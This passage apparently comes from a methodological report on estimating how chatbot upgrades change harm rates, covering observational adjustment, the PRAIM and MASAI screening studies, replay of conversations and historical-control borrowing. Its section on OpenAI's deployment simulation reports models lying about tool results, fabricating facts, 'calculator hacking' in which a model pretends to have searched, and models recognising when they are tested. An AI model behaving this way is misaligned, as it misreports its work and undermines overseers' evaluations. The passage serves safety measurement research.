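Platform logs resemble chatbot logs much more than medical records do. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) used 663 Facebook experiments that had randomly withheld an ad campaign from some users. They set this control group aside and split the users who were eligible to see the ads into those who saw at least one, 77% in a typical campaign, and those who saw none, who became the new control group. They adjusted for differences between the two groups using more than 5,000 features, including age, interests, recent purchases from the advertiser, and Facebook's estimates of how likely each user was to buy.

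The table gives the median lift, which is the percentage by which an ad increased an outcome.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity-score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning, the cross-fitted approach described earlier, did better than matching but still gave a median lift for purchases almost five times too large. Expressed as ratios of outcome rates, its median lifts were too high by factors of 1.18 for purchases and 1.42 for early steps. Errors of that size could hide the effect of a typical chatbot upgrade or make an effect appear where there is none.

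The two groups were on the same platform in the same weeks, and Facebook measured their outcomes in the same way. The problem was that Facebook chose each ad through an auction, based partly on the advertiser's bid and a constantly updated prediction of what the user would do. It didn't store all the inputs, so no model could reconstruct the auctions later. Gordon and colleagues therefore blame the data more than the statistical methods. Both methods did somewhat better when an experiment had more users and when fewer of them saw the ad, because there were more unexposed people to choose from.

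A chatbot router could cause the same problem if it chose a model using a live estimate of difficulty that the company didn't log. A complete switch avoids this particular problem, because no algorithm decides which users get B.

*Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) also used Facebook data and had much better results. The study examined how much people's sharing of information and media influences their friends to do the same. Friends tend to share similar things anyway, so a naive comparison overstated the influence by 320%. Adjusting for demographics and other common variables hardly helped, but adjusting for past behaviour closely related to the behaviour under study removed 91% of the bias, leaving an overstatement of about 29%. A model with more than 3,700 past behaviours removed over 97%, and its estimates were statistically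 indistinguishable from those of a large randomised experiment.

Both Facebook studies had thousands of covariates, so their number doesn't explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that friends share the same things because of long-standing interests, which past behaviour records well, whereas an ad auction also depends on what is happening at that moment. For chatbots, this suggests that a record of a user's earlier requests of the same kind could be more useful than hundreds of general features. However, new users have no such record, and a person in a sudden crisis may have nothing relevant in theirs.

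### AI in German breast screening

PRAIM, a study of AI in German breast screening, applied propensity weighting to an AI system in everyday use (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The study followed 463,094 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023, and analysed 461,818 of them. Two radiologists read each examination and could choose between their usual software and a viewer with AI support. An examination counted in the AI group if at least one of them used the AI viewer.

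The AI viewer tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" that prompted radiologists to look again if they passed an examination the AI had rated highly suspicious.

The radiologists could see the normal tag before choosing their software, and some read the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer, then switched to the old software for the rest. They switched partly because the AI viewer lacked a useful zoom function, and partly because suspicious cases were easier to discuss if everyone had marked them in the same software. As a result, the AI group contained more of the easy examinations. The next table, calculated from the study's counts, shows the effect.

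| AI's tag | Share of AI group | Cancers found per 1,000 | Share of control group | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 59.4% | 0.13 | 53.3% | 0.23 |
| Not normal | 40.6% | 15.7 | 46.7% | 12.5 |
| All | 100% | 6.4 | 100% | 6.0 |

The raw rates probably understate how useful AI support was, because the women in the AI group were already less likely to have cancer. The study's team had not anticipated the behaviour that caused this difference. They learned of it by talking to radiologists during data collection, and had to change the analysis plan. They used simulations to choose a new method, and only one of those they tried was both unbiased and precise enough.

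That method used overlap weights, with a propensity score based on the AI's tag and the "reader set", the radiologists who read the examination. The tag works as a covariate because the software computed it for every woman, including those in the control group, before anyone read the images. Eisemann and colleagues treat it as a stand-in for whether a woman had cancer, which nobody could know at that point. The reader set matters because radiologists differ in skill and in how much they like using AI. Some rarely used the AI viewer and others used it for most examinations. Overlap weights give the most influence to radiologists who read some examinations with the viewer and some without it.

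The next table shows how much each covariate mattered. The first two rows come from the raw counts, the second after standardising both groups to the same mix of tags. A recall means a woman has to come back for more tests.

| Adjustment | Difference in cancer detection with AI | Difference in recalls with AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | +8% | +16% |
| AI's tag only | +23% | +28% |
| AI's tag and reader set, overlap weights | +17.6% | −2.5% |

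The final detection rates were 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, a relative increase with a 95% interval from 5.7% to 30.8%. Detection was higher with AI in every row, so the direction of that result doesn't depend on the weights, but the recall result does. Before the study adjusted for the reader set, AI seemed to send many more women for further tests, and afterwards it seemed to make no significant difference. Apparently the radiologists who recalled more women also used AI more. If the study had not recorded who read each examination, researchers could have attributed the extra recalls to AI.

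The detection result stayed at 17.6% after further adjustment for age, breast density, screening round and the presence of a supervising radiologist. A placebo analysis with no real AI effect gave an estimated difference of 0.8%, which Eisemann and colleagues take as a sign that no confounding remained. But the interval around that estimate ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the test could have missed an error more than half as large as the main result.

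The tag is also crude, because "not normal" includes both slightly and highly suspicious examinations. Before weighting, 3.7% of the not-normal examinations in the AI group were suspicious enough to trigger the safety net, compared with 3.3% in the control group. If some of that difference remained after weighting, it would exaggerate the benefit of AI. Including the software's underlying suspicion score in the propensity model would help check for this.

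### The Swedish randomised trial

Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI support, so radiologists' preferences couldn't affect which group a woman was in. But MASAI tested a different product from PRAIM, in a different workflow. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, MASAI's software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, whereas in PRAIM two radiologists read every examination.

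*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports MASAI's interim results for the first 80,033 women. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports the later results.

| Outcome | PRAIM, with and without AI | MASAI, with and without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.7 and 5.7 | 6.1 and 5.1 (interim); 6.4 and 5.0 (full) |
| Women recalled | 3.7% and 3.8% | 2.2% and 2.0% (interim) |
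| Interval cancers | Not yet known | 12% fewer with AI, not statistically significant |
| Radiologists' reading workload | Not directly compared | 44% lower |

MASAI makes PRAIM's main finding more believable, since AI increased detection in both studies. But we can't use it to check whether PRAIM's weights were right, because MASAI's interim detection ratio of 1.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 1.5, is compatible with both PRAIM's weighted increase of 17.6% and its raw increase of 8%. The effects on recalls differed slightly in direction between the two studies, which their different workflows could easily explain.

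The rate of interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next, is closer to a harm rate than the detection rate is, because some detected cancers would never have caused trouble. In PRAIM, the clearest increase in detection was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that doesn't always become invasive, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. If AI prevents harm, fewer women should develop interval cancers. MASAI's 12% reduction in these cancers is encouraging but too uncertain to settle the matter, and PRAIM's effect on them can't be assessed without two to three years of follow-up.

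### When adjustment tends to work

Knowing why people ended up in one group or the other seems to matter more than a sophisticated method. PRAIM's team could correct for the radiologists' habits because they had discovered those habits and recorded the tag that caused them. Facebook had far more data on each person, but not the data its auctions had used. When everyone is switched to a new system at once, the date determines each person's group, and the analyst can't adjust for the date.

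Measuring the same outcome in both groups also helps, and a developer can do that by using one grader for both. A detailed history helps when it covers the behaviour in question, as the study of sharing on Facebook shows. A short history helps less, as the job-training data show. Imbens and Xu contrast those data with a study of lottery winners that had six years of earlier earnings and passed its placebo tests.

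The track record is least informative about outcome drift. RCT-DUPLICATE, the Facebook advertising study and PRAIM all drew both groups from roughly the same period, so their successes don't show that weighting works when the control group comes entirely from an earlier period. The median error of 13% in the claims studies may therefore not apply when comparing A with B using a chatbot log from before the switch.

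Published comparisons may also be unusually favourable to reweighting. RCT-DUPLICATE's team chose trials that seemed possible to reproduce with claims data, and Carrigan and colleagues could use only nine of 217 Roche trials. Researchers almost always knew the trial's result when they tried to reproduce it, and Wang and colleagues found a public protocol or registration for only 35% of the studies in their review. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 16 studies that were published before the corresponding trials. Those studies markedly overestimated the benefits of treatment, by a factor of 1.31 for deaths. However, RCT-DUPLICATE's team registered predictions for two trials that were still running, and both predictions agreed with the eventual results.

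A chatbot developer that has run randomised tests of earlier upgrades could build a more relevant record of the method's accuracy. For each test, it would replace the randomised control group with the previous month's reweighted log and compare the resulting estimate with the randomised one. The record should include every upgrade tested, because leaving out the cases where the estimates disagreed would make the method look more accurate than it is.

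## Replaying old conversations and randomising a small share of traffic

A chatbot developer can give exactly the same message to A and to B and compare the replies, which a drug researcher can't do because a patient who has taken one drug can't return to their earlier condition and take the other. Replaying B's traffic through A can estimate A's harm rate on that traffic without weights. It can't show how a user would have responded to A's reply, so for harms that depend on that response, the developer has to keep some people on A.

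### Running each model on the other's messages

Suppose a grader can recognise every harm in the running example from the model's first reply. Replay then fills in the two missing cells of this table, in harms per 100,000 conversations:

| Source of the first messages | A's replies | B's replies |
|---|---|---|
| A's log | 29.0 (logged) | 23.2 (replayed) |
| B's log | 67.0 (replayed) | 53.6 (logged) |

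Running B on A's messages gives the effect on the old traffic, and the developer can do it before releasing B. Running A on B's messages gives the effect on the new traffic, but the developer has to wait until B has some users and needs a working copy of A.

Because both models receive the same text, nothing in the text can confound the comparison, including details that topic labels and embeddings miss. The user's hidden traits can't affect the reply either, as long as the replay includes everything the model received, which may be more than what the user typed. For example, when developers use the image model DALL-E 3 through its programming interface, GPT-4 rewrites their prompts by default, and users never see the new version, according to *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024). A log of what people typed would therefore be the wrong input for replaying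 the image model by itself.

Replay also removes some of the drift over time, since the developer can run both models on the same day with the same filters and grader. It helps with poor overlap too. In the earlier example, 100 of A's agentic tasks had to represent 12,500 of B's. With replay, the developer can run A on all 12,500 if the files and tools they involve can be recreated.

The developer can also run each message many times, because a model's replies are partly random. If both models answered each of B's 250,000 first messages ten times, we would expect about 1,675 harms from A and 1,340 from B. The interval around the ratio of 0.80 would shrink from 0.65–0.99 to about 0.74–0.86. This narrower interval assumes that many different messages provoke the harms. If a few dozen messages provoke most of them, repeated runs mainly measure those few dozen more precisely, and the true uncertainty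 is larger.

### What a replayed reply leaves out

Most conversations continue after the first reply, and the user's next message depends on that reply. The developer can replay a later turn by keeping the conversation up to some message and having the other model continue, but the earlier replies still come from the original model.

Replay can hide a real increase in harm. In the earlier example of a more flattering model, B caused 4.8 harms per 10,000 conversations and A caused 2.9, because B drew more people into discussing a crisis. If the developer has B continue A's conversations from the third message, only 10% of those conversations concern a crisis, so B's rate also comes out at 2.9 and the developer misses the whole increase.

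Agents that search the web or edit files are harder to replay, because each step depends on what their tools return. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes two options. The new model can receive the tool results recorded for the old one, or it can act on live systems, which have changed since the recording. Using recorded results is safe and takes few resources, but if the new model opens a file that the old one never opened, there is no recorded result to give it. Williams and colleagues point out that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms that the test is meant to forecast.

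People may also write differently for a better model. To test this, *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* randomly assigned 2,059 people to DALL-E 2 or one of two versions of DALL-E 3, without telling them which, and asked them to reproduce a target image. Replaying old prompts can't detect this change, because it keeps the prompts fixed. Replay also can't show what happens outside the conversation, such as whether anyone follows a dangerous instruction.

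### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues tested replay on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They call the method deployment simulation. For each upgrade, they:

1. Picked user messages at random from the outgoing model's recent conversations, and discarded everything after them.
2. Had the new model write the next reply.
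3. Used fixed grading instructions to label that reply for each kind of misbehaviour.
4. Ran the same graders on the new model's real traffic after release, to check the forecast.

They tracked 20 categories for GPT-5.4. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine were dishonest or evasive behaviour, such as lying about tool results.

They first asked whether replay could predict if a problem would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Those prompts give a prediction for each of the 27 changes in disallowed content mentioned earlier.

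| Size of the actual change | Predictions | Replay right | Challenging prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |

Replay did very well on the large changes, predicting the direction correctly 92% of the time. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model passed every prompt, so the test couldn't predict a direction. Without extremism, the gap is much smaller, with replay right on nine out of ten and the challenging prompts on seven. On smaller changes, neither method did much better than a coin toss. A developer can't know before a release which changes will be large, so it can't tell which of its forecasts are 92% reliable.

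Replay also forecasts the rates of harm. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some categories are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that put them in roughly the right order would produce a high correlation.

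For GPT-5.4, replay failed the harder test of beating a forecast that nothing would change. Replay was closer than the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual (the no-change forecast) | GPT-5.4, replay forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
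| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A few common categories have most of the influence on the score. Replay's correct prediction that lies about tools would triple almost exactly offsets its failure on fabricated facts. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted a large fall in this behaviour, but it became three times as common. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method for now.

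Replay showed some ability to find new problems. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search through the replayed conversations would have found it before release. That is one example, found in hindsight, of a fairly common behaviour. OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. It has continued to use the method, and replayed recent GPT-5.4 conversations with GPT-5.5 before releasing that model.

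### Changed traffic and imperfect replay

A forecast can miss because the new model's traffic differs from the old one's, or because the replay doesn't reproduce real use accurately. Williams and colleagues separated these by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own traffic after release. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

forecast/actual = (GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's traffic)/(GPT-5.4 replayed on its own) × (GPT-5.4 replayed on its own)/(actual)

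The first ratio measures the change in traffic, and the second measures the quality of the replay. With a perfect replay, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, so imperfect replay must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the replay system generated text differently from the live product, a problem they have since corrected.

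A changed mix of traffic isn't an error if the aim is to estimate how switching models affects the harm rate on fixed traffic. Correcting an inaccurate replay system is also easier than recovering an unrecorded confounder. Replaying a model on its own log is a good placebo test, because any difference from the logged rate beyond chance comes from the replay.

Until that test gives clean results, the developer should replay both models instead of comparing one model's replay with the other's log. For harassment, for example, GPT-5.2's actual rate was 56.0 per 100,000, but its replayed rate was only 37.6. GPT-5.4's replayed rate was 36.5. Comparing GPT-5.4's replay with GPT-5.2's log would suggest a fall of 35%, while comparing the two replays suggests a fall of 3%. The actual rate rose by 13%, so comparing the replays gives a much closer estimate.

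Even this precaution leaves large errors. Across the 27 disallowed-content predictions, the change we calculate from the two replays differs from the actual change by a median factor of about 1.4, compared with about 1.5 if we assume no change. Part of the remaining error comes from changed traffic and part from chance, since many categories had only ten or twenty cases. Still, B's advantage over A in the running example is a factor of 1.25, so a developer would need a considerably better replay to detect it reliably.

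A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better. When asked to tell real use from tests, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% for conventional evaluations. The researchers also found that GPT-5.2 mentioned its overseers in its written reasoning in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of replayed ones, compared with 62% and 76% in two groups of conventional alignment tests.

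To replay agent sessions, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tool results. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A judge model then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both models were built on GPT-5.4, so a stronger judge might do better. The researchers also chose sessions for which they had a complete copy of the code, which will rarely be available for outside companies' customers.

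### Replay with public conversations

Outsiders can't see a company's logs, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 continue 100,000 WildChat conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The average forecast from WildChat was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private logs. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more.

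Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended this to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. That is precise enough to tell a rare problem from a common one, but far too imprecise to compare two successive models. Within each category, the models' order on WildChat had an average rank correlation of 0.57 with their order in real use.

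The six categories most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools, had errors about 37 times as large as the others. WildChat contains little agentic work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader recognise dishonesty. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, so lacking it matters less than the age and type of the conversations. A regulator without access to logs can use WildChat to find large problems, but not to establish that a new model is slightly safer than the last one.

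### Adding a small experiment

Some outcomes, such as whether a user acts on a wrong answer, depend on the reader as well as the reply. Jin and Syrgkanis show how to estimate these by combining replay with a small randomised experiment. They use replay to find what each model would have written, and the experiment to estimate what that text would have led to. Logs can't reliably provide the second estimate when users choose their own model.

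If r(x, m) is the average outcome in the experiment when reply m follows message x, then

value of a model = average of r(x, m) over messages x and over the replies m that the model writes to x

In this invented example, replies are either direct or cautious, and the outcome is the share of users who act on a wrong answer.

| Kind of reply | Share of A's replies | Share of B's replies | Outcome in the experiment | Outcome in the logs |
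|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 40% | 60% | 6% | 1.5% |
| Cautious | 60% | 40% | 2% | 2.5% |

With the experiment's outcomes:

A: 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6%

B: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4%

With the logged outcomes, A would score 2.1% and B 1.9%, which reverses the order. Direct replies look harmless in the logs because experienced users prefer the more direct model and check its replies.

The main theorem proves that replay and the experiment are together enough to find each model's value. The logs aren't needed for this, however large they are, and only help to make the estimate more precise. The proof requires that:

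- the experiment really does assign models at random, to people who represent the population of interest
- replay produces the same replies as real use would, and the experiment includes replies of the same kinds
- a given user reacts to a given reply in the same way in the logs, the experiment and later use, whichever model wrote it
- once we know the recorded input and the model, the user's hidden state has no further connection with the reply.

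The last condition is the most restrictive because it limits the method to single replies. To study harms that build up over many exchanges, the developer has to randomly assign users to whole conversations with A or B and compare the results directly.

At the other extreme, if the harm is entirely in the text, a grader can determine r(x, m) from the message and the reply alone. Replay is then enough without the experiment, provided the grader is accurate.

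The experiment must contain similar replies, which is a serious obstacle for rare harms. At A's rate of 67 per 100,000, we would expect about one harmful reply among 2,000 randomised conversations, too few to estimate how people react to harmful replies. The method suits more common outcomes, such as whether users follow medical advice or accept faulty code.

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of using the logs on two tasks, summarising news articles and repairing software. The summaries, patches and scores were real, but the researchers created the "logs" and "experiments" by resampling them, so the benchmarks compare estimators but don't test the theorem on actual users. The next table gives the average loss from using the estimates to choose a model for each article, compared with choosing the best one. Scores run from 0 to 1.

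| Logged cases | Randomised cases | Experiment only | Logs only | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0123 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0123 | 0.0120 |

Pooling the logs with the experiment helped when there were only 20 randomised cases, but with 200 the experiment alone did at least as well. Small differences in score mean little, because the experiment-only method scored 0.0170 in one setting and 0.0140 in another when the only change was the number of logged cases, which that method doesn't use. Pooling had the best average rank across all 48 settings, but the experiment alone beat it when the researchers changed the scoring to count only excellent summaries, with an average loss of 0.0376 compared with 0.0423.

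In the coding task, one method used the logs to learn a simplified description of each patch, based on features such as its size. It was among the best methods when the score depended mostly on those features, but fell behind when fixing the bug counted for more than about a quarter of the score. Logs of user ratings could mislead a harm study in the same way, because a pleasant answer can be dangerous.

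Doubly robust estimation, usually a sensible default, did badly with small experiments. For the method that used only the experiment, it raised the error in the models' estimated values from 0.084 to 0.161 because the correction term depended on too few cases. Jin and Syrgkanis advise confirming any deployment decision with a live randomised test.

### Keeping a few users on the old model

For harms that develop over a conversation, the best control group is a random set of users who keep A while everyone else gets B. With the running example's rates of 67 and 53.6 per 100,000, the earlier sample-size formula gives about 527,000 conversations with each model. If only 1% of users keep A, about 295,000 conversations with A are enough, because B's much larger group gives an almost exact estimate of its rate, but the product then needs about 30 million conversations in total. If B is safer, the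 users who keep A will suffer about 40 more harms than they would have with B. Correlation between conversations from the same user raises all of these numbers.

A smaller product can keep a control group that is too small to be conclusive and supplement it with A's old log, as in the hybrid design used in drug trials. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* explains that consistent historical data can increase power and precision, but inconsistent data can bias the estimate and produce false positives.

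One way to strike that bargain is a power prior, which counts each historical case as a fraction α of a current one. *An Adaptive Information Borrowing Platform Design for Testing Drug Candidates of COVID-19* gives a version for event rates that discounts both the historical events and the historical time at risk. Applied to A, it becomes approximately

A's rate = (m + α × h)/(n + α × t)

where m and n are the harms and conversations in the randomised control group, and h and t are those in A's weighted log. At α = 0 the log has no influence, and at α = 1 it counts in full.

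Suppose the control group has 50,000 conversations, which would contain about 34 harms at a rate of 67 per 100,000. A's weighted log is equivalent to 242 harms in 361,000 conversations, so at α = 1 it supplies 88% of the estimate. The next table shows the typical error (root mean square error) in the estimate of A's rate, per 100,000 conversations. Drift is how much the weighted log overstates A's current rate.

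| Drift | Control group only | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | Weighted log only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.6 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 11.0 | 7.1 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| 15 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 13.8 | 15.6 |
| 30 | 8.6 | 13.6 | 26.6 | 30.3 |

Without drift, full borrowing cuts the error by almost two-thirds. It remains better than using the control group alone until the drift reaches about 11 per 100,000. The placebo comparisons in the earlier example suggested a drift of about 6, at which borrowing is worthwhile. The hidden change in acute crises caused a drift of 15, at which full borrowing increases the error. Setting α at 0.1 sacrifices some precision in the first case to protect against the added error in the second.

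α is hard to choose without knowing the drift. According to Zhu and colleagues, treating α as unknown and inferring it from the data adapts poorly, because the data contain very little information about it. Several proposed rules set α from the observed agreement between the two control groups, but with 34 harms in the smaller group, that agreement is mostly due to chance.

Test-then-pool has the same problem in a simpler form. The analyst tests whether the randomised controls and the old log differ, pools them fully if the test finds no significant difference, and otherwise discards the log. With a drift of 15, a test at the usual 5% level would detect the difference only about one time in five. The rest of the time, the analyst would pool the groups and estimate A's rate at around 65 instead of the correct 52. B, at 53.6, would then look 18% safer than A when it was 3% more harmful. Large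 drift is less of a problem because the test would detect a drift of 30 about seven times in ten.

Selective borrowing keeps only the historical cases that agree with the randomised controls. Zhu and colleagues explain that in a drug trial, an analyst can compare each external patient's outcome with the outcome predicted for a similar patient from the randomised controls. This works poorly for a single conversation, which almost always ends without harm under any conditions. Borrowing by kind of conversation makes more sense. In the crisis example, the analyst would ideally keep A's ordinary conversations, which hadn't drifted, and reject the sensitive ones. But the sensitive conversations caused most of the harm, so little useful history would remain.

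The safest kind of borrowing, called prognostic adjustment, uses the old log only to build a model that predicts harm, then adjusts the randomised comparison for the model's predictions. The old outcomes don't have to match the new ones, because randomisation keeps the comparison valid even if the predictions are poor. For rare harms, however, the adjustment barely improves precision. A's predicted harm rate differs twentyfold between sensitive and other conversations, yet sensitivity explains only about 0.1% of the variation in outcomes, because even among sensitive conversations 499 out of 500 end without harm.

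No method of borrowing historical data corrects for a biased choice of that data. In *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls*, Chiam, König and Posch (2026) give an example with three old trials in which 15%, 20% and 25% of control patients responded to treatment. Dropping the third, perhaps because its data are old, lowers the average from 20% to 17.5% and makes the new drug look better. Leaving A's best month out of the log would have the same effect. Chiam, König and Posch warn that this bias can arise even when the old and new patients are fully comparable, and that methods that adjust the amount of borrowing may not remove all of it.

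Zhu and colleagues defend borrowing against critics who say that a small control group can't detect bias. They argue that it still gives partial protection, and that borrowing should be compared with a weak trial or with uncritical use of the old data. The table supports them on this point, since adding 50,000 randomised conversations to the log gives a smaller error than using the log alone at every level of drift shown.

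### When only the old log is left

Reweighting alone is the only option in a few situations. An outside investigator may have both logs but no way to run either model. A company may have deleted the text of old conversations for privacy and kept only topic labels and grades. Or the harm may develop over many exchanges, and the developer may have moved everyone to B on the same day. If A is gone but the messages users sent it survive, the developer can still run B on them. For harms that occur in a single reply, this gives the effect of switching to B on the old traffic.

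When replay covers only part of the harm, the developer can still use it to test the weights. The developer weights A's log to match B's traffic, counting only harms in first replies, and compares the resulting rate with the rate from replaying B's first messages through A. If the weighted log gives 30 per 100,000 and an accurate replay gives 22, either the covariates leave out something in the text or A's filters have changed. The weighted estimate for whole conversations probably has the same fault. If the two rates agree, the weights have passed this test, but they could still be wrong for later exchanges, where a user's unrecorded circumstances have more influence.
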